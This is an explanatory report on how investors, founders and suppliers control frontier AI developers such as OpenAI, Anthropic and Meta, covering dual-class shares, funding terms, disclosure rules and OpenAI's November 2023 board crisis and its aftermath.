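# Investor pressure, founder control and safety disclosure at frontier AI developers

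## Who owns and controls the companies that build frontier AI?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known in the West are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026.

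Frontier models are very expensive to build. Meta can pay for much of this itself, having made an operating profit of $83 billion in 2025, according to its *Proxy Statement* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were all losing money in June 2026 because of AI costs. They have covered their losses with money from investors. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a funding round that closed in March 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic a record $81.3 billion in November, when each first sold shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

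Investors who supply large sums may want a say in how fast a company moves and how careful it is. Whether they get one depends on the terms of the share sale.

### Shares, boards and funding rounds

A share is a piece of a company that normally gives its holder both a claim on the company's value and a vote. Shareholders elect a board of directors rather than run the company themselves. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Anthropic's board has seven directors, and Meta nominated twelve for election in 2026. Shareholders also vote directly on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter, which sets out the rights each kind of share carries.

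At the start, the founders own all the shares. To raise money, they agree with investors on what the company is worth, and the company creates new shares and sells them to the investors. Existing shareholders keep the same number of shares but own a smaller fraction of the company, which is called dilution. Companies repeat this in rounds, usually a "seed" round and then Series A, Series B and so on. In May 2026 Anthropic closed its Series H, in which it sold $65 billion of new shares at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. The buyers therefore got 65/965 of the company, or 6.7%. A shareholder who had owned 10% and bought nothing in that round would have ended with about 9.3%.

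In early funding rounds, the buyers are mostly venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies expecting most to fail and a few to return many times the investment. In later rounds, frontier AI developers also sell shares to large asset managers and other technology companies. Investors in private rounds often negotiate for more than the ordinary vote that comes with a share, and may ask for a board seat or a veto over a sale of the company. Control rights are legal powers to decide for a company, including these and the power to elect directors or replace the chief executive.

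### How ownership and control come apart

If every share carries one vote, a founder with 10% of the shares has 10% of the votes. A company with dual-class shares instead gives some shares more votes than others, usually to keep founders in control.

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder holds 10 of them, with ten votes each, and everyone else holds 90, with one vote each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%, which is enough to win any vote decided by simple majority. More generally, a founder who owns a fraction *s* of the shares, each with *k* votes against one for everybody else, has *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*) of the votes. With ten votes per share, the founder has a majority with anything more than one eleventh of the shares, or just over 9%, so a founder who started with all the shares could sell nine tenths of them and still hold a majority of the votes.

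Meta's Class B shares carry ten votes each and its Class A shares carry one. Class B made up 13.5% of all shares in April 2026 and carried 60.9% of the votes, based on the share counts in Meta's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). Founder Mark Zuckerberg holds nearly all of the Class B shares. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal posted by an investor network, the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), puts his voting power at more than 61%. The small difference probably comes from an earlier share count. Alphabet also has a third class of shares with no votes, which widens the gap between ownership and voting power. Its ten-vote shares are about 7% of the total and carry about 59% of the votes.

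Arrangements like these used to be unusual. According to data from finance professor Jay Ritter, reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, including 15 of the 31 technology companies. Over the previous four and a half decades, the overall share was about 10%.

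Extra votes are one way to separate control from ownership. A company can also sell shares that carry no vote, as Anthropic did to Amazon and Google, or let a body that owns little or nothing choose directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are financially disinterested, elects a majority of the company's directors but has no claim on its profits. "Founder control" therefore has to mean founders' ability to win shareholder votes or choose directors, whatever share of the company they own.

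### Legal form and the stock market

Most American companies are ordinary corporations, whose directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. The duty to balance these interests is not easy to enforce, since Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, lets shareholders, but not the people affected, sue when directors fail to do so.

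Once a company lists on a stock exchange, anyone can buy its shares there. Its first sale of shares to the public is called an initial public offering, or IPO. Before the IPO, the company must give investors a prospectus, which describes its business, finances, ownership and risks. In the United States, the prospectus is part of a filing called Form S-1. The company may first send a confidential draft for review to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets. Anthropic submitted its draft on June 1, 2026, and published its filing on October 26. Its shares began trading on November 19. OpenAI announced a confidential filing a week after Anthropic's, but said that it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company.

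Information belongs in a prospectus if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. The SEC reviews the prospectus but does not endorse the company or guarantee that the document is accurate. After the listing, the company must file quarterly and annual reports.

Private companies are exempt from nearly all of these disclosure rules. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker (2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*) that outsiders can hardly judge the quality of OpenAI's governance because the law requires the company to publish so little.

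### Safety practice and safety disclosure

Safety practice is the work a developer does to make its systems safer. It includes adding safeguards that block harmful requests, protecting the model from theft, and testing it for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help build weapons. It can also mean delaying a release or a training run. Safety disclosure is what the developer tells regulators, investors or the public about its systems' risks, the tests it has run and any incidents.

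A company may test its models carefully and publish almost nothing, or publish an impressive safety policy and quietly ignore it. OpenAI's public Preparedness Framework describes a process in which an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, or someone acting in that role, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Outsiders learn what the group recommended in a given case, and whether the chief executive followed the recommendation, only if somebody tells them.

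Disclosure takes several forms, for different readers:

- A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
- A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards.
- Reports to governments include notices of serious incidents. SpaceX names the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as laws that may require safety, transparency or incident reporting of it.
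- The prospectus, and the quarterly and annual reports after a listing, tell investors about risks to the company.
- Everything else is voluntary: research papers, blog posts, public commitments at government summits, and results that a company shares with outside testers.

Leaks and the testimony of former employees can be more informative than any of these, but they are not the company's own disclosure.

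Investors read a prospectus to learn what could lower the value of their shares. External harm, meaning damage to people who are neither owners nor customers and that the company does not pay for, matters for this purpose only if it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or lost business. A prospectus can therefore satisfy securities law and still leave out much that a neighbour, a voter or a safety researcher would want to know.

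### Who holds what in December 2026

The table covers the five developers named so far and four others. Safe Superintelligence is the company of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Thinking Machines Lab is the company of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The other two, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, are Chinese. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Zhipu AI is a spin-off from Tsinghua University.

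| Developer | Legal form | Largest owners | Who can elect most directors | On a stock market? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | Microsoft, about 27%; OpenAI Foundation, 26% | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit (all directors) | No; confidential filing in June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Amazon, 14.6%; Google, 13.4% (neither has votes) | Long-Term Benefit Trust (four of seven) | Yes, Nasdaq, since November 2026 |
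| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Alphabet, 100% | At Alphabet: founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, about 52% of votes | Alphabet only |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, about 13% | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% of votes | Yes, Nasdaq |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Ordinary Texas corporation | Elon Musk, about 46% | Elon Musk, about 82% of votes at listing | Yes, Nasdaq, since June 2026 |
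| Safe Superintelligence | Ordinary corporation | Not public; founders and venture capital funds | Not public | No |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Public benefit corporation | Not public; Andreessen Horowitz led the 2025 round | Mira Murati has the deciding board vote, by press reports of 2025 | No |
| DeepSeek | Chinese limited company | Founder Liang Wenfeng, about 84% in 2024 | Liang Wenfeng | No |
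| Zhipu AI | Chinese joint-stock company | Founders' group; venture and state-backed funds | Shareholders' meeting; founders' group was the largest bloc at listing | Yes, Hong Kong, since January 2026 |

Some of these entries are better supported than others. The SpaceX row is based on SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus from just before the listing. Musk's 46% is calculated from its share counts, which list him with about 6.1 billion of 13.1 billion shares. His total includes 1.3 billion shares that he can already vote but will keep only if the company meets certain targets. Funds of Valor Equity Partners, the firm of SpaceX director Antonio Gracias, hold the next largest block in the ownership table, at under 4%.

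*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes the exact stakes of Anthropic's two largest outside owners from the company's final prospectus. The figure for Page and Brin comes from critics of Alphabet's share structure in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. It is consistent with the number of ten-vote shares in existence.

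The figures in OpenAI's row are less certain. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) gives Microsoft 27% and the Foundation 26%, the stakes OpenAI announced at its restructuring in October 2025. Since then, OpenAI has sold $122 billion of new shares at a valuation of $852 billion, about 14% of the company. Unless Microsoft bought some of them, its stake would now be closer to 23%. The Foundation's stake is harder to calculate because it also holds rights to more shares. Those rights were worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, in addition to $140.2 billion in equity, according to *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026). Neither the share sale nor the Foundation's rights to more shares changes who appoints the board.

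Private companies do not have to publish a list of their shareholders, so the entries for Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and DeepSeek are based on press reports, some of them two years old.

No outside investor can elect a majority of the board at any of the five largest Western developers. Microsoft owns slightly more of OpenAI than the Foundation does but appoints no directors. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but have no votes. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined. SpaceX and Anthropic are both "controlled companies" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. This status allows them to skip some of the exchange's usual governance requirements, such as having a majority of independent directors.

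Shareholders without votes can still influence a company by refusing to invest in its next funding round. Amazon and Google have additional influence over Anthropic because they rent it the chips it runs on. Shareholders who can elect directors do not necessarily control how those directors act once in office.

Does dependence on investors who expect very large returns lead developers to test less, release sooner or disclose less than they otherwise would?

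A founder whom nobody can outvote may protect safety work from investors, but may also be free to make a reckless decision that only those investors could have stopped.

And do short development timelines squeeze out safety work regardless of who owns the company and who controls it?

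## How can investors influence a company's safety decisions?

Outside investors cannot choose most of the directors at the largest Western developers, so those who want a company to move faster or more carefully need other ways to influence it. Venture capital funds developed most of these methods for much smaller companies. The chip makers and cloud companies that now invest in frontier AI also have influence because they supply computing power.

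### Money in stages

A venture capital fund rarely gives a young company all the money its plan needs. In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, law professors Broughman and Wansley (2023) write that the fund usually pays for the next twelve to twenty-four months and agrees with the founders on milestones for the company to reach before the next round. If the company misses them, the fund can refuse to invest again or to recommend the company to other investors. Unless safety testing is one of the milestones, it takes time away from the work the company must do to secure its next round.

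Anthropic has much larger agreements of this kind with its suppliers. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares under a March 2026 agreement and promised up to $20 billion more on request. Anthropic's access to the additional money depends partly on its revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer payments tied to the revenue targets. Amazon promised up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity.

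A model earns nothing while it is held back for more testing, so a long enough delay could in principle cost Anthropic some of Google's money. Outsiders cannot work out how long a delay that would take, because the revenue targets are blacked out in the published contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The pressure is probably slight at present. Anthropic says that it has always exceeded the targets, and it expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales, several times what Google and Amazon still had to offer under these agreements.

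### Board seats, vetoes and conditions

The fund that invests the most in a round usually gets the right to appoint a director. Other funds may get a board observer or a right to information. A veto lets an investor block a decision, so it is of little use to one who wants a model released sooner. A veto over releases could help an investor who wants the company to wait, but vetoes over the terms of a sale of the company, such as a minimum price, are more common.

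Investors with a board majority have much more power, because they can replace the chief executive. In most start-ups they eventually gain a majority, but later than they used to. Broughman and Wansley cite data showing that venture capital funds controlled 37.3% of boards after the Series A round in 2002 and 10.1% in 2017. Funds have also become slower to remove founders. In a study from the mid-1990s, 40% of founders running their companies lost the job within forty months. Among companies that first raised venture capital between 2004 and 2014, about 15% had replaced the founder with an outsider within four years. The samples differ, but the gap is large.

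Investors can also attach conditions to a funding round. Some of OpenAI's investors, for example, made part of their money depend on a change in its legal form. A more routine term is the liquidation preference, which entitles investors to get their money back from a sale before founders and employees receive anything. Suppose a fund pays $50 million for half of a company. If the company later sells for $50 million, the fund takes all of it. If it sells for $1 billion, the founders and employees get $500 million. Founders therefore gain little from a modest success, which gives them a reason to try for a big one.

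### The threat not to fund the next round

Investors seldom need to threaten explicitly to withhold funding. According to Broughman and Wansley, founders are more likely to follow investors' suggestions because they know they will need more money from them, or at least a recommendation to other investors. A commenter on the 2024 research proposal *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* argues that a developer in a dispute with an investor must also consider potential future investors, who will look at how it treated its earlier backers.

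Investors' threat to withhold money is strongest against a company that is about to run out of it, which Anthropic is not. The company had $131 billion even before its listing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it also had about $900 billion in spending commitments, of which $70.7 billion fell due in the twelve months after September 30. No investor could therefore make it run out of cash within a year. Over a decade, however, it can meet those commitments only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep buying its shares.

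### Suppliers who are also shareholders

Nearly all of the $900 billion is for computing power and infrastructure, and much of it goes to companies that own part of Anthropic. Its agreements with three of them set minimum payments that it owes however little capacity it uses:

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about $114.5 billion | July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 |
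| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 |

Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to put things right, as Zinner explains.

More of Anthropic's suppliers bought shares in it during 2026. Roytburg (2026) reports that the memory makers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron joined its Series H round in May. In November, alongside the public offering, Google, Microsoft, Micron, the chip designers NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC bought a total of $26 billion of shares that carry no vote on general matters. Broadcom now leases equipment to Anthropic, owns part of the company and has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion to pay the rent on that equipment. The loans carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a breach period as defined in the contract.

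Suppliers also sell AI developers' models. Sales through cloud marketplaces run by companies such as Amazon made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

One way these arrangements could affect safety decisions is if a supplier threatened to use its contractual rights. The clearest opportunity for this is in Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, whose xAI is a direct competitor. The agreement covers up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity, at about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is running. From early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX would lose a very large customer by cancelling, but Anthropic would have three months to replace the capacity. Zinner cautions that suppliers having contractual rights does not show that any of them has used those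 rights to pressure Anthropic, and there is no public evidence that one has.

The payments can also create pressure without anyone making a threat. Commitments of $70.7 billion over a year come to almost $6 billion a month, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, by Mowshowitz's figures. Delaying a model would postpone revenue while most of the bills kept arriving. However, the minimum payments are due whether or not Anthropic pauses, which gives suppliers one reason to be patient. Their shares might fall in value, but their sales to Anthropic would be largely protected.

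### From monitoring founders to encouraging risk

Whether this influence harms safety depends on what investors want. The older academic view, which William Sahlman set out in 1990 and other economists developed, treats venture capitalists as monitors. They know less about a start-up than its founders do, so they may back a bad one. Once they have invested, the founders may slack off or spend the money on themselves. Investors guard against these risks by paying out money in stages, sitting on the board and keeping the power to replace the founder. On this view, investors restrain founders, including reckless ones.

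Broughman and Wansley think that investors, not founders, want more risk, and that founders have to be persuaded to take it.

Their argument starts from the way venture capital makes money. In data from one large investor in venture funds, about 6% of investments produced about 60% of the returns. This pattern, in which a few results account for most of the total, is called a power law. A fund that backs twenty companies can lose everything on nineteen and still triple its money if the last one returns sixty times the investment. The most successful funds in the data also had more loss-making investments than other funds. In a recent example, the venture capital firms Menlo and Lightspeed each held a stake in Anthropic worth about $25 billion after its listing (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*).

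Venture fund managers typically keep 20% of a fund's profits but do not share its losses, which strengthens their preference for risk. The pension funds and university endowments that supply the money can also tolerate failures, because a venture fund is a small part of what they own. A founder, by contrast, usually has most of their wealth and several years of work in one company.

Broughman and Wansley argue that the two sides settle this difference with an unwritten bargain. The founder pursues a strategy with a small chance of enormous growth. In return, the investors provide private benefits, which go to the founder rather than to shareholders in general. They may let the founder sell some shares early, keep the founder in charge when the company does badly, and find the founder a respectable job if it fails. One high-growth strategy that fits this bargain is "blitzscaling", in which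 a company grows as fast as it can by hiring people without vetting them, selling unfinished products and neglecting legal compliance.

The theory explains why investors might give up board control that is valuable to them. A simpler explanation is that too many funds are competing for the same founders. Broughman and Wansley accept that competition is part of the reason, but ask why funds do not just offer more for the shares and keep their control. They answer that a higher price leaves the founder with a larger stake in a company that may fail, which a cautious founder values less than job security or cash. This is plausible, but investor control would have declined in much the same way if competition were the only cause. The trends they cite also do not measure how much testing companies do or how many people their products harm.

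The theory also fits young companies such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab better than it fits Anthropic. Early backers of the young companies can still hope for a return of many times their stake. Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion at the end of its first week on the stock market, and a sixtyfold return from there would require it to be worth $96 trillion, not far below the annual output of the world economy. Its newest investors must be hoping for a smaller return, and its earliest ones already have large gains to protect.

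### An invented example

Suppose that a company has to choose between two plans. The figures are invented.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 50% | 15% |
| Fund's stake if the plan succeeds | $500 million | $3 billion |
| Fund's stake if it fails | nothing | nothing |
| Fund's expected value | $250 million | $450 million |
| Chance of an accident that costs outsiders $50 billion | none | 2% |
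| Expected cost to outsiders | nothing | $1 billion |

The fund prefers Plan B, which is worth $200 million more to it on average. The 85% chance of failure is not very worrying if the fund owns many companies. If twenty companies with independent outcomes all follow Plan B, the fund can expect three successes worth $9 billion in total, and has a 96% chance of at least one. If they all follow Plan A, it can expect ten successes worth $5 billion in total.

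The founder has only one company. Suppose their stake is the same size as the fund's and they own nothing else. Plan A is three and a third times as likely to succeed, so the founder should choose Plan B only if $3 billion would be more than three and a third times as good for them as $500 million. Many people would take the even chance of $500 million. If the investors have already let the founder sell $200 million of shares, failure is much less frightening, so the founder has less reason to be cautious and Plan B becomes more attractive.

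Neither of them has taken the accident into account. Plan B raises the combined expected value of their stakes by $400 million, from $500 million to $900 million, but imposes an expected harm of $1 billion on people who had no part in the decision. The founder's caution protects outsiders in this example only by luck, because it comes from a fear of losing money. A founder who likes gambling, or who cares more about being first than being rich, would choose Plan B without any encouragement.

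### What founders of AI start-ups reported in 2022

Few researchers have asked people inside AI companies about investor pressure. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American start-ups that relied on AI or related techniques. The companies had raised less than $50 million or had not gone beyond a Series B round. Seven interviewees worked in healthcare, six in business analytics, five in fitness and wellness, and the rest in other fields.

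Many of the entrepreneurs interviewed valued careful, sceptical scientific work, but said they had to deal with investors and customers who could not judge it or cared more about business goals. One compared venture capital to rocket fuel and said that very few businesses need it. The entrepreneurs described a culture that rewarded fast development and promises the technology could not yet meet, and one called "AI" itself "just a buzz word". They usually adopted the exaggerated marketing while trying to keep standards up internally.

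The study is now mostly of historical interest. The interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, none of the companies was a frontier AI developer, and the researchers recruited people through online groups and their own contacts. They also did not check whether the entrepreneurs' standards were as high as the entrepreneurs said. The study does show that financial pressure can change what a company tells outsiders before it changes the work, or without changing the work. Mowshowitz sees something similar in Anthropic's prospectus, which he thinks plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That is one commentator's interpretation, and prospectuses are cautious documents, but Anthropic had a reason to sound like a normal company when it was asking for more than $80 billion.

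### Why investors may want safety

The invented example assumes that an accident costs the owners nothing, but in practice they could lose customers. Anthropic's prospectus includes case studies of Walmart, the drug maker Eli Lilly and the telephone company Verizon. Large businesses like these can switch to another developer if a model leaks their data or deletes their files, so an investor who wants revenue to grow has a reason to pay for reliability and security. The incentive is weaker when the victim isn't a customer, because a customer who uses a model to write software may never find out that a stranger used the same model to plan an attack.

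Lawsuits could make shareholders pay for harm to strangers, but shareholders normally can't lose more than they invested. Suppose, in the example, that a court would make the company pay for the accident, and that every accident happened when Plan B had otherwise succeeded. The fund would lose its $3 billion stake in those cases. Its chance of a payout would fall from 15% to 13%, and the expected value of Plan B would fall from $450 million to $390 million, still well above the $250 million from Plan A. Liability would change the decision only if it cost the owners money in some other way, such as through insurance premiums that the company had to pay in advance.

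The most hopeful argument is that a pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose money in a catastrophe that damaged all of them, so it should not want one company to take that chance. This incentive grows with the size of the catastrophe. Suppose a pension fund supplied a tenth of the venture fund's money and owns a thousandth of everything an accident could damage. Ignoring fees, Plan B is worth an extra $20 million to the pension fund. At a 2% risk, the accident would have to cost more than $1 trillion for the pension fund's expected loss to exceed that gain. Diversified investors thus have a selfish reason to prevent a worldwide disaster but much less reason to prevent a $50 billion one. They would also need to know about the risk and have a way to act on it, which most shareholders in a frontier AI developer lack.

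Amazon, Google and Microsoft are in a similar position, with large businesses of their own to lose and far better access to information. But they also earn money when developers use more computing power. To sell its AI chips, Google has guaranteed up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it does not own, according to *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026).

### How much leverage do investors have?

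*Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* raises the possibility that developers can ignore their investors. According to the proposal, markets reward the pursuit of profit, but only on average and over long periods. In the short term, investors often fail to stop a company from making terrible decisions, as happened at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Their power over a single decision, such as whether to train a particular dangerous model, could be very small.

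Demand for Anthropic's shares in 2026 supports this view. Fortune (2026) describes demand for the Series H round as relentless. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the shares sold for $83 each in November, above the expected range of $70 to $78. Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks managing the sale also used their full option to buy another 147 million shares. Suppliers worth trillions of dollars accepted shares with no vote. When more people want to invest than a company has room for, it can replace an investor who demands faster releases with one who does not.

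Investors may influence a developer even when demand for its shares is high. Demand may be high because investors already expect the company to grow very quickly. They then don't have to press for growth, because the company knows what it promised and what would happen to its share price if it fell short. Demand can also disappear. If a developer has committed itself to years of payments while money is plentiful, investors may have much more leverage when money is scarce.

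The evidence from 2026 suggests that purely financial investors have little direct power over the most sought-after developers. Suppliers probably have more, because a company can replace a shareholder more easily than a data centre. Developers with less cash and fewer interested investors are likely to be more exposed to pressure from both. These are inferences from contracts and share sales, since nobody has published a systematic comparison of how investors' terms affect developers' safety decisions.

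A comparison of testing times and finances would need the dates when developers finished testing and released each model, their cash reserves, and the deadlines in their funding agreements. If investors have strong influence, testing should get shorter as cash runs low or a revenue deadline approaches, then return to its usual length once the money arrives. Testing times should depend on the model and on what competitors are doing if that influence is weak. The comparison would have to follow the same company over time, because rich developers also tend to have the most capable models, which may need more testing.

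Investors' response to a costly safety delay would also be informative. If a developer missed a target because it held back a finished model for safety reasons, its investors could waive the target, defer their payments or ask for something in return. Board minutes and amended contracts would show which they did, but outsiders usually see neither. Even the contracts that Anthropic had to publish leave out the targets.

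## What happened when OpenAI's board and its investors disagreed?

Outsiders seldom learn how a board and its investors settle a disagreement, but OpenAI is the main exception. Its founders gave it a structure meant to help it resist investors, and in November 2023 its board used that structure to dismiss the chief executive. Two state attorneys general and a federal court have looked into how the company changed after that.

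### The original design

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it could not sell shares. By 2019 it needed more money than donors were giving, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity.

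Investors accepted unusual terms. The subsidiary warned them in its documents that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to try, and advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

OpenAI also capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones. Someone who invested $10 million under the 100-times cap could receive up to $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the remaining $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

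A cap like this matters only if the company is hugely successful, which is the outcome venture capital funds depend on. In the invented example above, a cap of $1 billion on the fund's stake would cut the expected value of Plan B from $450 million to $150 million. The fund would then prefer Plan A, worth $250 million, which carries no risk of an accident.

OpenAI's structure gave investors, computing suppliers and employees no reason to stay with the company if the board did something they disliked. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had committed about $13 billion by 2023 and hosted OpenAI's models in its data centres.

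### November 2023, day by day

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Microsoft heard the news minutes before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned.

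On Saturday, investors pressed for Altman's return. One of them, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. In a memo to staff, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap called the dismissal a breakdown in communication and said it had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices.

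Altman went back to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Around midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

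On Tuesday, Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly offered to match the employees' pay. Late that evening, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return under a new board. Its members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind Altman's firing who stayed on. The old board won some concessions. Altman and Brockman lost their board seats, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. The employees' share sale went ahead a few months later.

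### Was it about power, trust or safety?

Many people concluded that investors and staff can undo a board's legal power. Nobody disputed the directors' right to dismiss Altman, and Microsoft had no vote to stop them, but it could have hired nearly everyone at OpenAI. If they had all left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with valuable models and almost nobody to develop them.

The employees may not have acted for money, although most stood to lose some. Two explained their reasons under oath in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever said he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Rosie Campbell, a former safety policy employee at OpenAI, also thought Altman's return was the best way to keep the company from falling apart, according to an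 account reposted by Sarkari Forms. People who owned shares had a financial reason to want the same thing. Sutskever put his own stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

The other reading is that the crisis is weak evidence about investors and safety, because the board and Altman had not fallen out over safety. As Stokel-Walker recounts, an independent review attributed the dispute to a breakdown in trust. The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review for the new board and finished in March 2024. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances as the cause. OpenAI published only a summary, and the directors who oversaw the review owed their seats to the settlement that brought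 Altman back.

Testimony at the trial made it harder to separate questions of trust from questions of safety. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, and that Murati said Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. McCauley's deposition, also in the Sarkari Forms repost, described a "culture of lying" and accused Altman of dishonesty about the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it did not need one. David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk as an expert on nonprofits, said that a board could not accept such conduct if it had happened, Piedmont Exedra reports, but his role was not to establish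 whether it had.

Campbell described a model that went into use in India before OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. She did not think the model was very risky, but wanted the company to set strong precedents while the stakes were low, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

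None of this shows that the directors were trying to stop a dangerous model. But a board depends on the chief executive to tell it whether a safety review took place. If the board cannot trust the answer, it cannot oversee safety, even if every model so far has been harmless. So the review's finding and the former directors' complaints can both be true.

The crisis shows that OpenAI's board could not replace the chief executive against the wishes of nearly all the staff and its most important partner. It is less clear whether the board could have done so with a better explanation. The directors gave employees almost nothing to weigh against the threat to their company and their shares. Evidence of a specific danger might have divided the staff, which would have made Microsoft's offer much less of a threat.

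### Money that depended on a new structure

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation. According to press reports, the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a more conventional for-profit company within two years. Some reports said the investment would turn into debt instead. The investors also wanted the cap on their returns removed.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed in March 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion. The first $10 billion came soon afterwards. SoftBank told its shareholders that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by December 31, 2025.

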